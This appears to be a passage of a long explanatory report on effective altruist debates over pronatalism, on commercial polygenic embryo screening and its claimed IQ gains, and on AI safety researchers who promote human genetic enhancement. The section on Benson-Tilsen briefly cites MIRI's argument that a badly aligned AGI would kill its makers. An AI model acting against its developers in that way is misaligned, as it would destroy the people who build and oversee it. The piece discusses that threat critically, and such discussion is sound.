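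After hearing the couple on Clearer Thinking's podcast in May 2023, a forum member put the cost of an additional birth through direct subsidies at about $300,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that donors could save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100 by funding malaria prevention. Even someone who values creating a life as highly as saving one would therefore get almost a hundred times as much value per dollar from the malaria charity. The member found one possible exception in American car-seat rules, which by one estimate prevent about 8,000 births a year. At GiveWell's $3,100 per life, changing them might be worth some $25 million annually. But the member doubted that most effective altruists value creating a life as highly as saving one.

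Forum members had published a more thorough assessment on 15 November 2022, the day the United Nations expected the world's population to reach 8 billion. They assumed that longtermism and the total view are correct, which is about as favourable to pronatalism as assumptions could be. They attributed only about 15 per cent of recent American economic growth to population growth and thought that training more researchers might be a better way to increase economic growth. They also expected any group that kept its birth rate high to make up a growing share of humanity, so that a decline would eventually reverse. They concluded that more population growth would be good, but that its benefits were orders of magnitude smaller than those of effective altruism's main causes.

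Pronatalists also met an objection based on animal welfare, which they rarely meet elsewhere. A regular listener to the Collinses' podcast, who had once been strongly pronatalist, reopened the 2022 warning thread to argue that each additional person causes years, perhaps hundreds of years, of suffering for farmed animals. The listener made an exception for parents who raise their children to care about animals. Others have replied that people also displace wild insects and fish, which could reduce suffering because those animals' lives may consist mostly of it. A participant in a later debate said that having children is "an incredibly inefficient way of maximising your destruction of insects". Nobody can settle this disagreement without knowing what insects feel, but the objection applies equally whoever the parents are.

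### The debate in 2025

Forum members returned to the subject without the Collinses. *Demographic Decline as an X-Risk Amplifier*, a forum post on how shrinking populations might worsen other dangers, calls the topic a "significant gap" in the movement's discussions. In 2025 members debated whether depopulation would be bad, after one of them reviewed *After the Spike*, a book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso. The reviewer described low fertility as "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around", a much stronger claim than most longtermists make. Moderators asked members to take care with remarks about race, gender and ethnicity.

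Others disagreed, for much the same reasons as in 2022. One participant wanted more mainstream funding for work on depopulation, but not at the expense of AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty. A researcher who had helped with the book rated their agreement that depopulation is bad at only 60 per cent.

Spears and Geruso argue for more people in general, and members discussed their argument without calling for anyone's exclusion. The Collinses had asked for more people of a particular kind and had talked of becoming a dominant faction. That difference probably explains much of the hostility toward them, although members also disliked the length and self-promotion of their post.

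### What surveys show about priorities

Surveys reach many more people than forum threads do. In the 2022 survey of the movement, global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, closely followed by biosecurity (Jamie E and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*). Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, which about 1,850 people answered. AI risk and global health shared first place, and about 70 per cent of respondents considered each a top or near-top priority. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next, while climate change and mental health ranked lowest.

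Birth rates do not appear in the 2024 results because respondents could only rate the causes on a list, and birth rates were not on it. The omission suggests that the researchers didn't consider birth rates a major cause within the movement, but the results don't show how many respondents privately worry about them.

Neither the surveys nor the forum votes measure the opinions of people who work at AI safety institutions. Forum voters are self-selected and don't have to say where they work. The published survey results compare respondents by traits such as age, gender and involvement in the movement, but not by employer. Someone who rates AI risk highly may not work in AI safety. Surveys of organisations are much smaller. Rethink Priorities, which runs the community survey, questioned 25 people at a 2024 meeting of the movement's leaders and got seven replies from other organisations. Its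 questions were about hiring and funding.

Many AI safety researchers have never taken part in effective altruism, so a score of -38 on its forum is not evidence of their views. Those who do take part could see from the votes and comments that arguing for selective pronatalism there in 2022 damaged a newcomer's reputation. A researcher who privately agreed with the Collinses would have had good reason to keep quiet, so silence from AI safety staff is weak evidence that none of them agreed.

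## What embryo-screening companies sell and what the genetics supports

The Collinses mentioned embryo screening only in passing when they wrote to effective altruists, but it is the part of their lives that critics most often call eugenics. Its potential effect on a family's children, or on a population, depends on how well anyone can predict a trait from a few cells. Four American companies lead the business in late 2026, and they promise quite different things.

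### From egg retrieval to a ranked list of embryos

This kind of screening requires IVF. The woman injects hormones for 10 to 12 days so that many eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them. The laboratory fertilises the eggs. Five to seven days later, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*).

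Clinics have biopsied embryos for decades to look for extra chromosomes and for disorders caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Most traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so predicting them requires reading much more of the genome. The few cells taken in a biopsy contain very little DNA, and sequencing destroys it, so technicians have to copy it many times first, and the copying introduces errors.

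GeneSmith (2026), a pseudonymous employee of the screening company Herasight, compares the companies' methods in *The practical guide to superbabies*, posted on LessWrong. Genomic Prediction reads about 1.7 million points in the genome where people commonly differ and infers much of the rest. Orchid sequences the whole genome. Herasight can do this too, or it can reconstruct an embryo's genome by combining detailed sequences from both parents with data from the crude chromosome test that many clinics already run. Couples whose frozen embryos have had that test can therefore use Herasight without another biopsy.

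The company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up many small genetic effects. Each variant the embryo carries is weighted by how strongly it goes with a trait, which geneticists estimate by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults.

Parents receive a report with a row of scores for each embryo. GeneSmith, who has talked to dozens of them, says most rule out any embryo with an unusually high risk of a serious disease, then pick the one that scores best on one or two things they care about, usually IQ or an illness in the family. A few weight every trait in a spreadsheet. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly, who now works for Herasight, covers why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

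### Four companies and their evidence

Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021, and Orchid entered the market in 2023. Both companies screened only for disease. In 2025 Nucleus began to sell predictions of IQ, height and eye colour, and Herasight followed within weeks with its own IQ score. The offers and prices below come from GeneSmith, NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* and Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* on Astral Codex Ten.

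| Company | What it predicts | Price | Published tests among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Disease risks | $3,250 for five embryos (2025) | Disease scores lose roughly a quarter of their effect |
| Orchid | Disease risks | Reportedly $10,000 per embryo for its most thorough product | Seven disease scores, with no significant loss |
| Nucleus | Disease risks, IQ, height, BMI, hair and eye colour, baldness, acne, left-handedness | About $9,250 (2025) | Nine disease scores |
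| Herasight | Disease risks, IQ, height, BMI, longevity | $50,000, or from $20,000 without IQ, height and ADHD | 17 disease scores, one with a small loss, and IQ |

Orchid says it does not screen for IQ. *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* (Fabo, 2026) reports that the company denies accusations that it helped parents, including Elon Musk, do so. Orchid's customers could still get IQ scores elsewhere. In its early days, Herasight worked entirely with data from other companies, including Orchid, and added the predictions those companies refused to make. Nucleus also started out by scoring data from Genomic Prediction. Once a couple has an embryo's genome as a file, the company that produced the file has little control over which traits others look for.

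The last column of the table matters most. A score can predict well among strangers partly because it picks up differences between families, such as ancestry or social class, which are useless for choosing between embryos with the same parents. The proper test is whether the score predicts differences between siblings. Genomic Prediction has published such tests, but its website gave the larger, unadjusted figures. Herasight warns in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that customers can't tell whether their results mean anything unless companies validate their scores and explain their methods.

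Nucleus has attracted the most criticism. According to Astral Codex Ten, Herasight found that Nucleus's ADHD score used 12 variants and implied that they explained 3 to 6 per cent of the differences between people, while the leading published score uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1 per cent. Nucleus's chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, denies misleading anyone, and the company has since released a preprint by Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*. GeneSmith accepts that the preprint's results are strong, but nine scores are a small part of what the company sells. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict intelligence and appearance. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer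 Baby* criticises Nucleus for making genetic counselling optional.

Nucleus's best-known critics have ties to its competitors. GeneSmith works for one and owns shares in another. Alexander has used Orchid and Herasight on his own embryos, and wrote his essay after Herasight asked him to cover its results. He says the essay probably reflects Herasight's view more than the other companies'. The complaint about ADHD is still convincing because it compares Nucleus's figures with published ones that anybody can look up.

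Patients are suing Genomic Prediction over an older product, its chromosome test, which they say led them to discard healthy embryos, according to The Independent's *Patients misled by genetic-testing companies and discarded healthy IVF embryos, lawsuits claim* (2026). The lawsuits do not concern polygenic scores.

### How much the top-scoring embryo gains

The average benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, follows from a short formula:

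gain = i(n) × SD × r × √(1/2)

SD is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. The term r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and r² is the share of the differences between people in that trait that the score explains. The term i(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so each additional embryo helps less than the one before.

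The square root of one half appears because embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do. Suppose scores vary in the population with variance V and people pair up at random. The average of two parents' scores then has variance V/2, because averaging two independent numbers with the same variance halves it. The children as a whole still have variance V, as their parents' generation did, so the other V/2 must come from the random half of their genes that each parent passes on. This is the only source of differences among one couple's embryos, so their scores have a standard deviation √(1/2), or about 0.71, times that of the population.

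The highest-scoring of n embryos is expected to score i(n) × 0.71 standard deviations above the couple's average, where i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Each standard deviation of score is worth r × 15 IQ points, where r is the correlation between the score and IQ. With five embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ, i(n) is 1.16, r is 0.224 and the gain is about 2.8 points. With ten embryos and a score that explains 16 per cent, r is 0.4 and the gain is about 6.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points for ten embryos corresponds to a score that explains half the variance, about three times the most that any company claims.

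### From 2.5 points to 9

The best-known independent estimate of the IQ gain from embryo selection is much lower than what companies now advertise. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, *Cell*, 2019) used the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired at random on a computer, to simulate the embryos each pair would have had. The score it used explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the usual number from one round of IVF. These results roughly agree with the theoretical formula, which gives 3.4 and 2.6.

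Researchers also tested a height score on 28 real families with about ten grown-up children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. The score did better than chance, which would have picked the tallest child in about three families, but it was still wrong in most of them. Height is also much easier to predict than IQ.

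When Alexander tried Herasight's calculator, by contrast, it predicted a gain of 5.9 points from five embryos and up to 9 from twenty. Most of the difference comes from a better polygenic score. Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that Herasight's score explains 16 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, a large British research database. That is nearly four times as much as the score in the 2019 study explained. The gain almost doubles as a result, because it grows with the square root of the variance explained.

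The remaining difference has to do with how Herasight defines r. Among siblings, its researchers found that the correlation fell from about 0.41 to 0.36, a fairly small loss. They then corrected for errors in the test. UK Biobank measured people's reasoning with 13 questions in a few minutes, and people who take such a short test twice often get different results. Noise of this kind hides part of the relationship between genes and ability. Dividing 0.355 by the square root of the test's reliability, which is about 0.61, gives a correlation of 0.46 with the underlying ability. The formula then gives these gains in IQ points:

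| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 16% | Herasight's corrected correlation (0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

The last column closely matches Herasight's advertised range. A commenter on Aporia, a magazine that covers embryo selection favourably, used Herasight's calculator and got about 7 points for ten embryos, which also fits. The claim of 9 points therefore has some basis, but it requires twenty embryos, or about four rounds of IVF at five embryos per round. GeneSmith estimates that each round costs $14,000 to $40,000.

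Correcting for a noisy test is standard practice, and it makes sense here because parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test. A better reason for caution is that Herasight keeps secret how it calculates its score, which is a commercial product, so nobody outside the company can recompute the 16 per cent. However, its researchers ran similar checks on a weaker score made from published data and found much the same pattern among siblings.

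Analysts disagree about how much further the scores can improve. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a large study of siblings to estimate that the common variants in such scores could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. He calculated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points, and noted that a person's IQ result changes by 8 points on average when they retake a test after 30 days. *Embryo selection*, an older analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, put the ceiling at 9 points because it assumed that such variants explain 33 per cent. Herasight's score explains about 13 per cent among siblings before the correction for test error. If Gusev is right, today's best score is therefore already close to the maximum for this method, and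 large further gains would have to come from rare variants or better tests.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, presumably between the highest and the lowest. A couple who would otherwise have picked at random would gain only half of that, about 7 points, which is almost the same as Herasight's figure. Parents without the test would not deliberately implant their lowest-scoring embryo, so the larger number is mostly useful for advertising.

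### What makes the benefit smaller in practice

The formula assumes that every embryo can become a child. Carmi Lab, which was behind the 2019 study, points out in *Questions and answers on our paper* that many healthy-looking embryos never lead to a birth. If half of a couple's ten embryos would fail, the couple are in effect choosing among five, and the gain drops from 6.5 points to a little under 5. Older women produce fewer embryos, and with fewer than five the benefit shrinks fast. People also tend to marry others like themselves, which can make their embryos more alike than the formula assumes.

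Most scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because geneticists built them from the DNA of people of European descent. Herasight's own figures show that a couple of European ancestry with five embryos can cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for a couple of African ancestry. The companies say they are working on this, but they depend on governments and researchers to collect and share the data.

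Parents who select for several traits gain less on each. If they weight two unrelated scores equally, the gain on each falls by about 30 per cent, so 6.5 IQ points become about 4.6. Selecting for one trait can also worsen another. Carmi Lab mentions that genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. Alexander replies that nobody whose child got into Harvard would worry about the slightly higher risk of anorexia. He adds that most of the known genetic correlations between diseases are helpful or close to zero, so selecting against one disease usually lowers the risk of others. He is probably right about the known correlations. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, is more concerned about unknown ones, and told NPR that parents who choose blue eyes might be choosing a disease without knowing it.

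The companies' disease figures look far more impressive than their IQ figures, partly because some diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. Gusev's example is severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing among ten embryos lowers a child's expected index by only one or two points, but it cuts the number of people above 40 by about 45 per cent, because most of them are only just above it. Somebody at 39 has nearly all the health problems of somebody at 41, so the 45 per cent figure overstates the health benefit. Cancer figures don't have this problem, since a person either has cancer or doesn't.

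The benefit of screening also depends on how parents choose among embryos. According to Gusev's summary, *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* and a related paper found that only excluding high-risk embryos lowers the relative risk of a disease by less than 10 per cent, while always choosing the lowest-risk embryo can lower it by close to 50 per cent for some diseases. Parents who choose the lowest-risk embryo for one disease can't do the same for all the others.

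### Doctors' objections and parents' interest

NPR reported in May 2026 that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics holds that polygenic scores can't yet give reliable estimates for embryos. Klugman called the scores "not yet ready for prime time" and said current evidence doesn't support their accuracy, safety or clinical value, least of all for complicated traits like IQ. Capalbo and colleagues, whose review had the support of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, want clinics to offer screening only as part of research. They chose not to review IQ and other non-medical traits because they saw no clear medical benefit in selecting for them. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the subject has divided scientists.

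The companies say their estimates are state of the art and carefully validated, and that people also condemned IVF when it was new. Justin Schleede, who runs Herasight's laboratory, told NPR that "these are very predictive scores". Sadeghi appeals to freedom, telling parents that critics don't get to make the choice for them. Alexander finds the professional bodies' statements vague and argues that objections such as the risk of stigma would rule out any medical treatment.

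The doctors are right that nobody has followed screened children into adulthood. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the practice experimental because most of the data come from models, not births. But tests on adult siblings are a good substitute, since siblings differ genetically just as a couple's embryos do. The objection that nothing supports the scores' accuracy is too strong for scores that have passed such tests. It fits much better when a company sells scores it hasn't tested this way. Klugman's worries about hidden trade-offs and misleading sales talk apply even to accurate scores.

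Capalbo and colleagues found that American IVF patients and the public have mostly positive attitudes to polygenic screening, while health professionals are cautious and doubt its clinical usefulness. Martschenko and Trejo, who favour strict regulation, also cite surveys in which many prospective parents were interested, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. This support may not extend to testing for intelligence, which only a minority approved of in surveys reported by the EA Forum's encyclopedia.

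Far fewer people have bought the service than say they are interested. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Genomic Prediction had supplied disease scores for only about 5,000 of the 120,000 embryos it had screened when its chief scientist spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Herasight once told a reader that it had served about 80 customers. By May 2026, the companies NPR covered said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. GeneSmith writes that sign-ups reach a new record almost every month, and that about a third of his friends are going through IVF just to get the screening.

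### Effects on a family, a population and inequality

A couple who already need IVF and have a serious illness in the family can benefit a good deal. GeneSmith describes a woman with type 1 diabetes whose husband carries a variant that cuts the risk of the disease by about 97 per cent. The couple now have four embryos that will almost certainly not develop it. A healthy, fertile couple who want a more intelligent child benefit much less. GeneSmith estimates that most people will pay $55,000 to $150,000 in total. About 1 per cent of egg retrievals put the woman in hospital.

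Such a couple can't be confident of the result, either. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case with ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, close to Herasight's. The child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, but could easily end up between 88 and 125, and would have about a one in four chance of being below average. They made the generous assumption that the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything genes contribute. The bioethicist James Tabery fears that parents who paid for a smart child will blame the child for not being smart. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) complains that start-ups like Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

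Embryo screening at its present scale has almost no effect on the population as a whole. Between 2 and 3 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. If every couple using IVF chose the best of five embryos for IQ, with a score as good as Herasight's, the national average would rise by about an eighth of a point. Kirkegaard greeted Herasight's score with the hope that "maybe we aren't doomed by dysgenics after all". Even someone who shares his fear should find little comfort in a gain that small. It is about a quarter of the decline used above to illustrate Bostrom's argument, which was itself a mild half a point per generation.

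If every couple chose the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 16 per cent of the variance in IQ, the average would rise by several points, with the largest proportional changes at the extremes. The share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to about one in 240. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has imagined a test that gives a child a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". That is more plausible than it sounds if admission depended on IQ alone, but the child's chance would still be small.

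Alexander does think about whole populations. He argues that governments should be "begging people to select embryos" because selection would save them money on health care, and that the technology could close half the IQ gap between poor and middle-income countries. This is a eugenic aim by the broad definition used here, although participation would be voluntary. It is also far-fetched, because the scores work worst in many of the populations he has in mind and every mother would have to go through IVF.

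If only the rich buy embryo screening, its effects could become noticeable well before everyone uses it. If the richest tenth of families all chose the best of five embryos for IQ and nobody else did, their children would gain about 5 points relative to other children, a third of a standard deviation, on top of the advantages money already buys. Their grandchildren could gain again. Martschenko and Trejo warn that social inequalities "could turn into biological ones". Because the scores work less well in people of non-European descent, screening would also add a racial gap to the economic one.

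Alexander expects prices to fall, as they did for mobile phones and genome sequencing. A genome cost about $100 million to sequence in 2000 and costs around $100 now. Lower prices are plausible for the genetic analysis, but he admits that the price of IVF has hardly changed in 25 years. Israel pays for its citizens' IVF, and other countries could do the same. Martschenko and Trejo want regulation in the United States, where companies face few rules, and point to Britain, France and Germany, which have banned polygenic selection, though with loopholes. A ban in one country doesn't stop people who can afford to travel, so it might restrict the practice to the rich.

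Some people who favour embryo screening also worry about how companies sell it. In the comments on GeneSmith's guide, one LessWrong member called it a "red flag" that Herasight leaves IQ out of its $20,000 product, since adding it would cost the company almost nothing. The member wanted the community to press clinics to end the practice. A moderator selected the guide for promotion on the site and hoped it would lead to the birth of someone who would not otherwise have existed. Many rationalists are enthusiastic about embryo screening, including for intelligence, and say so under their own names or long-standing pseudonyms.

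## AI safety researchers who turned to human genetic enhancement

A small group of people in and around the rationalist community in Berkeley, California, believe that nobody alive is clever enough to make advanced AI safe, and they hope that genetic technology will produce people who are. Parents who buy embryo screening mostly want to benefit their own child, but this group cares about genes because of the danger from AI. That makes the group the most direct link between AI safety and the genetic selection of children.

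### From MIRI to the Berkeley Genomics Project

The best-documented case is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician and former doctoral student at the University of California. According to Mother Jones (2026), he worked for seven years at MIRI on how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and came to believe that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to find the answer. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit unaffiliated with the university, to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes him calling technology for smarter humans "one of our best hopes".

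Benson-Tilsen calls the technology "reprogenetics". The term covers any means of letting parents choose their children's genes, from today's embryo screening to germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. He wants it to achieve "strong" intelligence amplification and is much less interested in a gain of a few IQ points. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a post about grants he helps to recommend, he describes the goal as "enabling people to be geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose".

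TsviBT gives his research on AI as the reason he turned to human genetic enhancement, so his later career is stronger evidence about his former employer than a later career usually is. By July 2023, he was recommending human intelligence enhancement as one of two neglected ways to reduce existential risk from AI (TsviBT, 2023, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*). The other was to understand AI researchers so deeply that they could bear to hear that their success would kill everyone.

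### Four premises

Benson-Tilsen's argument works only if four assumptions are true. The first is that people of today's ability can't solve alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue what humans want. The second is that genetic technology can produce people of much greater ability. The third is that someone can hold AI back until those people grow up, and the fourth is that they will then make AI safer rather than simply build it faster.

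He thinks alignment is extremely hard. In *FAQ*, a forum post about whether AI will arrive too soon for his plan, he compares the task to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon within 15 years. He thinks the field lacks insight and that more money would not supply it. He thinks trial and error would not supply it either, because a badly aligned AGI would kill its makers before they could learn from the mistake. MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, uses the example of alchemists, who often felt sure they knew how to make gold. On this view, today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from a mistaken one.

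Many AI safety researchers disagree. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a family of projects that would use existing models to help align later ones. MIRI answers that a model able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous. A commenter on the strategy update that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong raised another objection. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and argued that so few attempts can't show that the problem is beyond unenhanced humans. That seems right, because seven unsuccessful years are some evidence that a problem is hard, but not that nobody can solve it.

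Geneticists can learn which variants matter from people who are already alive. Benson-Tilsen considers this the great advantage of genetics over brain implants or drugs for adults, which would require a researcher to wait a year for one data point from each volunteer. But embryo screening can't produce anything close to the ability he wants. With the best correlation Herasight claims, a couple would need more than a billion embryos to expect a gain of 30 IQ points.

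He therefore relies on techniques that nobody has yet made work for this purpose in humans. One is in vitro gametogenesis, the making of eggs or sperm from ordinary cells. It would resemble the iterated embryo selection that Shulman and Bostrom described if it were combined with repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory. Another is repeated editing with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

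Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that editing is difficult because CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely test only a few cells, so it can't confirm before implantation that the edit has worked in every cell. Newer methods make fewer mistakes, and in one study of ordinary body cells they caused unwanted insertions and deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits. But so many variants influence intelligence that a large gain might take hundreds of edits. At one error per 500 edits, an embryo with 300 edits would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one error.

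Benson-Tilsen writes that reprogenetics "probably doesn't need end-to-end testing", because living people already provide so much data. This looks too confident. Nobody has ever been born with all the favourable variants at once, so data from living people can't show whether the variants' effects keep adding up, and the first real test of that would be a child.

He doesn't expect his plan to win a race against AI. He calls a pause or ban on AGI research a top priority, but writes that stopping AI without a longer-term solution is like bailing water out of a leaking boat and never patching the hull. MIRI is stricter and insists that enhanced researchers could help only if the race to superintelligence stops first. The genetic plan therefore depends on an international agreement to stop the race, and none exists yet.

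Writing as tsvibt (2025), he defends the last premise at greatest length in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He admits that he partly defers to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on how to reduce the risk. He also borrows a "reversal test" from Bostrom. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the danger. But the first claim is much less obvious than he makes it sound. A less intelligent humanity would probably have taken longer to invent computers, and someone who expects AGI to kill everyone should count that delay as a gain.

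His better arguments are about judgement. Smarter leaders of AI companies might realise sooner that they are endangering themselves. If many people who were plainly more able than today's AI researchers all warned against AGI, the researchers would find it harder to dismiss their critics as ignorant. Both things could happen, but the people who build AI are already much more intelligent than average, and most of them haven't stopped building it.

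Benson-Tilsen grants that clever people can deceive themselves, and his *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why his plan might backfire. He also expects wisdom and sanity to be harder to raise than IQ. He hopes that if enough parents use the technology, some of the resulting geniuses will have those qualities by chance, but others will lack them.

MIRI responds that smarter humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, which would make them far easier to trust than an AI. It accepts that they might try to seize power, but thinks the danger is manageable if they "start out visibly altruistic" and become more intelligent only slowly. That safeguard would work for adults but not for embryos, because nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic.

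### Whether the children would grow up in time

Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at around 20 per cent, according to Mother Jones. His estimate seems to have hardly changed as AI has improved. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 per cent over the following 45 years. Spreading that 40 to 45 per cent evenly over the 45 years also gives a total of about 20 per cent by 2050.

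A commenter on *New cause area*, his appeal to effective altruists on the EA Forum, pointed out that a child needs at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Nobody knows when the first enhanced child could be born. In 2025 Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, said that with good funding somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations estimated that research into the risks alone would take much more than a decade. Even if the edits did make the children geniuses, the first would start work around 2050 on Berry's schedule and closer to 2060 on the organisations' estimate.

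AI companies' leaders expect AI to advance much faster. Arb Research recorded the dates by which they thought AI could do all AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035, when a child born in 2028 would be seven. One company's leaders expected superintelligence by 2030.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be confident it will, and that even a modest chance of a long wait makes the work worthwhile. In a supporting calculation, he assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, that it would kill everyone, and that enhanced people would permanently end the danger 50 years from now. Faster work on genetics would bring that date forward to year 40, saving humanity if AGI would otherwise have arrived in between. With a yearly chance of 5 per cent, humanity has a 12.9 per cent chance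 of lasting 40 years and a 7.7 per cent chance of lasting 50, so the faster work raises its chance of survival by about 5 percentage points.

The same method works for other forecasts, counting from 2026:

| Forecast for AGI | Chance it has not arrived by 2050 | Chance it has not arrived by 2060 | Value of rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2050 (Benson-Tilsen) | 80% | 73% | 6 points |
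| 5% every year | 29% | 17% | 5 points |
| 10% every year | 8% | 3% | 1 point |
| 50% by 2030 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

His reasoning holds up surprisingly well in the first three rows, because reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would be worth a great deal. But the figures are based on the assumption that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-ten chance, a 5-point reduction would become half a point. In the last row, which is closest to what the company leaders expect, the plan is worth almost nothing unless governments stop AI first.

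He also disputes the short forecasts themselves. He argues that current AI gets most of its abilities from imitating huge amounts of human work and is poor at forming new concepts. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is at the end of 2026, now that AI systems produce original research.

His point about funding doesn't depend on dates in the same way. If every donor believes that AI is near, they will all fund only quick projects, even though a sensible mixture would include some slow ones. He asks whether an altruist would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up intelligence amplification. This is a reasonable argument for a few people to work on amplification, but not for many.

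He suggests, with less confidence, that a credible plan to cure diseases with human brainpower would weaken the case for building AGI, though he presumes the effect would be small. Sam Altman has invested in Preventive, an embryo-editing company, and still runs OpenAI.

Making adults smarter would avoid the wait, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such a project if somebody funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that funding, he expects it to take decades too. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, the skull and the blood-brain barrier keep treatments out, and each experiment would take months or years.

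### The Reproductive Frontiers Summits

In June 2025 the Berkeley Genomics Project brought about 100 people to Lighthaven, a converted hotel that rationalists use as a home base. The three-day Reproductive Frontiers Summit covered embryo selection, embryo editing and the experiences of exceptionally gifted children, Undark reported. Benson-Tilsen wanted investors to meet companies, scientists to meet entrepreneurs, and parents to learn about the science. Attendees could use what they heard but could not disclose the names of speakers or participants, although the organisers later published some of the talks.

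The Harvard geneticist George Church spoke by video link. Stephen Hsu, the physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, predicted that future historians would "highlight this meeting" when they studied how humans took control of their own evolution. The speakers also included Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who has criticized some work in the field. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and Greely called the experiment "criminally reckless" in a 2021 book.

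Berry gave the frankest talk, with a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He argued that parents at risk of passing on a serious disease can nearly always pick a healthy embryo instead of editing one. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that supports him on this point. It found that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit from editing, because so few couples would pass the disorder to every embryo. Berry thought almost everyone in the room wanted "a smarter baby, or things along those lines".

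Several participants told Undark that Crémieux, a pseudonymous writer on race and intelligence, attended. The Guardian has linked the pseudonym to Jordan Lasker, who had spoken at the Natal Conference less than three months earlier. Benson-Tilsen could not confirm or deny that the writer attended. If the participants are right, the pronatalist and rationalist gatherings shared at least one guest. His presence would also suggest that a reputation for race science did not keep someone from being admitted, though Undark does not describe him as a speaker, and one guest out of 100 reveals little about the rest.

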